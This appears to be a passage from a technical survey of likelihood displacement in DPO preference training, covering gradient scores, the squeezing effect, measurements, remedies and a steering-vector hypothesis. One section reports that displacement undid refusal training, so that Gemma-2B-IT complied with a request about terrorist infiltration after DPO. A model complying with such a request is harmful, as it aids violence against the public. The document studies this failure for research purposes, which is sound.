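The score has the same form as the condition on the gradients, and a higher score predicts a larger fall. The full analysis has a coefficient between −2 and 2 for every pair of positions. Most of these were positive in the models examined, so the score uses 1 for all of them. The analysis also treats the hidden states as parameters that training can change freely, which is not true of a real network, so the score needed an empirical test.

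In one experiment, researchers scored every pair in UltraFeedback, took 512 pairs from around each of five points in the ranking, from lowest to highest, and trained on each group separately. The preferred answers' log-probabilities fell more in groups with higher scores and rose in groups with low scores. Neither the number of edits separating the two answers nor the inner product of their last hidden states predicted the falls.

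The score also depends on length. Over 99% of the inner products between hidden states were positive for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, so a longer dispreferred answer generally adds more terms that lower the preferred answer's probability. In the extreme case where every hidden state is the same unit vector, a 20-token preferred answer and a 50-token dispreferred one have a score of $20 \times 50 - 20^2 = 600$. Swapping the lengths gives −1,500.

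*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the same tendency in terms of meaning. It suggests that an update on one answer also affects answers with similar meanings, and that this may cause displacement. When the answers were independent, one gradient step on a single pair raised the probability of the preferred answer, lowered that of the dispreferred one and barely affected an unrelated third answer.

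#### The squeezing effect

Even without similar hidden states, lowering an unlikely token's probability can concentrate probability on the most likely token. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, calls this the squeezing effect. Suppose four tokens have probabilities 0.60, 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01. A gradient step that lowers the fourth token's log-probability raises each other logit in proportion to that token's current probability. With a step size of 1, the probabilities become 0.68, 0.25, 0.06 and 0.002. The second and third tokens also lose probability, although the step penalised only the fourth.

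At the position where two answers diverge, the log-partition terms cancel in the DPO gradient, along with their effect on the logits. At later positions, the gradient pushes down the dispreferred answer's tokens without this cancellation. *MaPPO* (2025) describes the result as a transfer of probability from all other answers to the most confident one. If the preferred answer is not the most confident one, it loses probability too. *Gradient-Gated DPO* describes a separate pattern, "valley collapse", in which answers that already had low probability are suppressed especially severely.

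Since squeezing comes from lowering a token's probability, it can also affect losses that fail the shift test. Ren reports a related effect in GRPO, "lazy likelihood displacement", in which correct answers gain little probability or lose some. He traces it to particular tokens in the incorrect answers and proposes not penalising them during training. Replacing DPO with GRPO therefore does not necessarily avoid the problem.

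#### Is the decline inevitable?

*MaPPO* also summarises an argument from later work by Rafailov and others that DPO must lower the preferred answers' likelihood. It uses the identity

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\Big] = -\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi) \le 0$$

The average log-ratio over the reference model's own answers falls as soon as the policy departs from the reference model. It follows that the average also falls over preferred answers only if those answers, taken by themselves, are distributed like samples from the reference model. A supervised stage on the preferred answers makes that more plausible. But if two answers are equally likely and judges always choose the same one, a policy can raise that answer's probability from 0.5 to 0.9 even though the average log-ratio over both answers falls. Razin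 and colleagues also found displacement without the supervised stage, so this property of the average cannot be the only explanation.

### When displacement reverses safety training

In one experiment, Razin and colleagues used DPO to train two chat models to refuse unsafe requests. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt, and a judge model marked refusals as preferable. The models already refused most of the time, so in over 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals. In those pairs, training had to separate two similar answers, as with "No" and "Never".

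The refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with similar drops on test prompts. In one example from *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026), Gemma-2B-IT initially refused a request for steps by which a terrorist organisation could infiltrate a government agency, but complied after DPO training. Nothing in the data rewarded helpfulness, so a trade-off between safety and helpfulness cannot explain the change.

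Training with the same loss on a separate set of human-labelled answers from many models caused neither displacement nor a drop in refusals, so the choice of pairs determined whether the harm occurred. Razin and colleagues note that direct preference training has generally improved performance on ordinary instructions, which suggests that displacement is often benign there.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

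Later papers have followed the two log-probabilities through training. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) trained GPT-2 Medium on 100 pairs from HH-RLHF, a public set of assistant conversations, and reports these averages:

| Epoch | Preferred answer | Dispreferred answer | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −247.2 | −258.9 | 11.7 |
| 100 | −280.5 | −334.5 | 54.0 |
| 1,000 | −308.3 | −436.9 | 128.6 |

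The margin grew by 117 while the preferred answers' log-probability fell by 61, a drop in probability by a factor of more than $10^{26}$. The run made a thousand passes over 100 pairs, which is far more training than developers normally use, but the log-probability had already fallen by 33 after 100 passes.

The effect also occurs in models that take images as input. *ACPO* (2026) reports that under DPO the preferred answer's implicit reward rose early in training, then fell markedly after step 1,000, while the dispreferred answer's reward also fell. A short run could have missed the decline. The paper's method, which treats the two answers asymmetrically, kept the preferred reward fairly steady and directed most of the optimisation pressure at the dispreferred answer.

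In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), by contrast, the preferred answers' rewards stayed between −0.072 and 0.052 while the dispreferred reward reached −14.2. The training loss included a supervised term on the preferred answers, which may explain why their rewards stayed flat, but the paper did not test the same setup without it.

### Remedies and the class of losses

Filtering the data is the only one of these remedies that leaves the loss unchanged. In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues kept the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, and refusal rates rose instead of falling. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but refusal rates fell again when they kept more. Filtering discards most of the data and requires running the model on every pair to compute the scores.

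Adding a supervised term, $-\lambda s_w$, means that the loss no longer depends only on the margin. For one small step on a pair with DPO weight $u$, the preferred answer's log-probability now changes in proportion to

$$(u + \lambda)\,\|g_w\|^2 - u\,\langle g_w, g_l \rangle$$

With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\rho = 20$, $u$ is only 0.012. A supervised term with $\lambda = 0.1$ still keeps its full weight, so it can restore probability that the preferred answer lost earlier. In the refusal experiment, such a term prevented the drop, but filtering raised the refusal rates more. ORPO's results at different values of $\lambda$ showed that a supervised term does not guarantee that the preferred answers gain probability.

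*DPO-Shift* (2025) reduces the push against the dispreferred answer by multiplying that answer's log-ratio by a factor $f$ slightly below 1, which gives the loss $-\log\sigma(\beta(q_w - f q_l))$. If both log-ratios fall by 20, with $\beta = 0.1$ and $f = 0.95$, the quantity inside the sigmoid falls by 0.1 and the loss rises. The paper proves that this change raises the preferred answer's probability at the expense of the margin, and its experiments on Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2 7B show the same effect. The toy model is an extreme case of this trade-off. The probability of "No" stops falling only when $f$ is at most 1/6, and at $f = 1/6$ the margin stops growing.

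Other methods fix the absolute level of the scores. Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2024) observed in *Cal-DPO* that the preferred answers' implicit rewards fell below zero during DPO training of Zephyr-7b-sft. With Cal-DPO's squared terms, they stayed positive and kept increasing. But comparisons do not determine the zero point of the reward, so Cal-DPO's targets of $\pm 1/(2\beta)$ set it by convention. With $\beta = 0.1$, the target makes the preferred answer 148 times as likely as under the reference model, which is impossible if the reference model gives it a probability of 5%. Cal-DPO also scored below IPO in the comparison by Gorbatovski and colleagues, so fixing the level did not guarantee better answers.

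*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) instead adds a term that keeps the total probability of the two answers roughly constant. The paper attributes displacement to the lack of normalisation in DPO's implicit reward, which does not account for answers outside the pair. The added term penalises the drop in total probability when both answers become less likely, so the loss fails the shift test by design.

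Xiao, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *InfoPO*, criticise supervised terms for protecting performance in mathematics while doing poorly on chat benchmarks. Yet their own loss also begins with one:

$$L = -\log \pi(y_w \mid x) + \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

The difference is in the second part, whose derivative with respect to the dispreferred answer's log-probability equals the ratio itself, so the downward push fades as that answer becomes unlikely. The paper claims to prevent the decline in the preferred answers' likelihood, but on Mistral 7B that likelihood still declined, though less than under DPO. The paper also overstates an imbalance in the DPO gradient when explaining displacement. It writes the gradient with $1/\pi(y_l \mid x)$ and concludes that the gradient becomes extremely large as $\pi(y_l \mid x)$ approaches zero. But $\nabla_\theta \pi$ shrinks along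 with $\pi$, and the derivative of a token's log-probability with respect to any logit is never larger than 1. Some imbalance remains, since the derivative with respect to the token's own logit is 0.1 if its probability is 0.9, and 0.99 if its probability is 0.01.

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) changes the KL penalty in the shared objective, as f-DPO does, to look for a score that resists displacement. Suppose, for illustration, that the score is the ratio $v = \pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Since $v_l$ cannot be negative, a score difference above 1 requires $v_w$ above 1, so the preferred answer must be more likely than under the reference model. A difference of 0.5 does not guarantee this, because $v_w$ could be 0.5 and $v_l$ could be 0.

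### Does DPO only add a steering vector?

A steering vector is a fixed vector that one adds to a model's hidden states while it runs, in order to change its behaviour. To support their claim that DPO amounts to adding such a vector, and so changes behaviour but not beliefs, Raina and colleagues trained LLaMA-2-7B with DPO on two public datasets, OASST1 and Anthropic HH, with $\beta = 1$ and the token embeddings frozen. For each held-out prompt, they subtracted the base model's final hidden state from the trained model's. The average of these shifts is their steering vector $v^*$. They report three main findings:

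- The cosine between an individual shift and $v^*$ was mostly between 0.92 and 0.96, where 1 means the same direction.
- When they put the shifts into a matrix, its second singular value was typically less than a tenth of the first, which means that one direction accounted for most of the movement.
- Subtracting $v^*$ from the trained model's hidden states brought its behaviour almost back to that of the base model.

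Adding the vector to the base model improved its alignment scores and reduced toxicity up to a point. At larger multiples of the vector, the answers drifted from the original request.

#### From the gradient to a common direction

The argument relies on the logit identity, which holds for one token in a shared context but not for whole answers. Even for one-token answers, the identity does not give a single direction across prompts. If "Yes" is preferred for half of the prompts and "No" for the other half, half of the gradients point along $e_{\text{Yes}} - e_{\text{No}}$ and half in the opposite direction, so with equal weights they average to zero.

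Jafari and colleagues therefore treat a common direction as a further approximation, not a consequence of the identity. Raina and colleagues say that the updates have low rank if the difference vectors cluster around a few attributes, such as helpfulness and honesty. Whether the vectors cluster this way depends on the data.

In one test, they calculated the DPO gradient at many points around a hidden state and found that it pointed in the same direction at all of them. The result had to come out this way, because for a fixed pair of tokens the one-token formula gives the direction $e_w - e_l$ at every point.

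There is also a gap between a gradient and a shift. Training changes the weights, and these changes alter the hidden states. If $J(x)$ is the matrix of derivatives of the hidden state with respect to the weights, a small step on prompt $x$ moves the hidden state for another prompt $x'$ by

$$\Delta h(x') \approx -\eta\, J(x')\,J(x)^{\top}\, \nabla_h L(x)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The product $J(x')J(x)^{\top}$ can rotate the gradient as well as stretch it, so the shift need not be parallel to $e_w - e_l$. Raina and colleagues report that hidden states project further onto the difference vectors after training, but they give no cosine between those vectors and $v^*$. A common direction is therefore an empirical finding about these models and datasets, and it does not follow from the loss.

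#### How strong the evidence is

The cosines are too high to result from averaging alone. If a thousand shifts in a high-dimensional space were unrelated, each would have a cosine of only about 0.03 with their mean. Raina and colleagues describe the update as "effectively rank-one", but at a cosine of 0.94, about 12% of a shift's squared length still lies outside the common direction. If no other singular value exceeds a tenth of the first, that remainder must spread over more than a dozen directions. These components could carry much of what is specific to each prompt.

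A constant shift $v^*$ in the final hidden state adds the same amount, $\langle v^*, e_k \rangle$, to token $k$'s logit in every context, apart from the effect of any normalisation before the output layer. It can make the model more likely to open with an apology, for example, but only the original hidden state can adapt that preference to the prompt.

The subtraction experiment confirms that the shifts are similar, but it does not separately test what the model has learned. If all the shifts are nearly equal, subtracting their average nearly restores the original hidden states, whatever training method produced the shifts. None of the reported measures would distinguish a change in beliefs from a change in behaviour, since they all score the model's outputs or describe the geometry of its hidden states.

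Raina and colleagues also find that the concentration is strongest in the upper layers, about layers 22 to 30. This is compatible with the middle-layer circuits reported in *Alignment may be localized*, because a change in a middle layer can pass through the network and appear as a consistent shift near the output.

#### Is the pattern specific to difference losses?

Raina and colleagues extend their conclusion to "related preference-based techniques" without listing them. Their algebra does not cover PPO, and their experiments cannot settle the wider claim because they compare base models only with DPO-trained ones, not with models trained by PPO or by supervised learning on the preferred answers. The starting model was pretrained but not tuned for conversation, so part of the common shift may reflect a general move towards writing like an assistant, which supervised training could also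 produce. Training models with DPO, PPO and supervised learning from the same base model, then comparing their singular values at similar KL divergences, would show whether DPO is unusual.

Other work suggests that the data and the model's existing representations contribute to the direction. In *Toward Preference-aligned Large Language Models via Residual-based Model Steering*, La Cava and Tagarelli (2025) construct a vector without training. They run the model on about 100 preference pairs and subtract its average internal activations for the dispreferred answers from those for the preferred ones. They report that adding the vector improved performance on mathematics and programming more than training with DPO or SimPO did. A useful preference direction can therefore exist without a DPO gradient. Their evidence that individual pairs agree on this direction is weaker, because they cite low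 cosines between the two answers in some pairs, which measure how much the answers differ but not whether the differences point the same way across pairs.

*MetaSteer* shows more directly that the DPO loss can train an intervention whose effect depends on the context, rather than a fixed vector. Jafari and colleagues used the standard DPO objective to train small adapters in the attention layers, on data covering many concepts. For each concept, they measured the cosine similarity between the adapters' average shift and a conventional steering vector. The similarity varied between concepts, though they caution that a low value does not rule out some other fixed direction.

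For comparison, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train steering vectors for mathematical reasoning in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*. They froze the model's weights, added a trainable vector to the output of one layer, and trained it with an RLOO objective on the model's own answers. This objective is not a function of a logit difference, but in Qwen2.5-Math-7B a vector at the last layer alone closed more than half the gap between the base model and full training.

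Much of that last-layer gain came from the vector's main effect, which was to make answers more likely to start with "To". Appending "To" to each prompt gave the unsteered model about three quarters of the same improvement. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the favoured opening was "Step", and the last-layer vector closed only a modest part of the gap. Vectors at most other layers also helped, and using one at every layer can match full fine-tuning.

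Sinii and colleagues also measured how a vector's effect changes as it passes through the network. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the shifts for different tokens had cosines of at least 0.8 with their average one layer after the vector was added. The cosines then fell, staying above 0.3, and rose again near the output. Vectors from all layers except the last produced similar average shifts at the final layer, with cosines of at least 0.75. Reinforcement learning can thus produce consistent shifts near the output, although here every shift began as the same added vector.

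These results show that a single vector can also produce large gains under a policy gradient, so a low-rank change is weaker evidence that the form of the DPO loss caused it. They do not establish that reinforcement learning normally changes a model in this way. Sinii and colleagues trained only vectors, whereas Raina and colleagues trained the network itself and then looked for a common direction. Full fine-tuning with RLOO or PPO might still move the hidden states in many directions.
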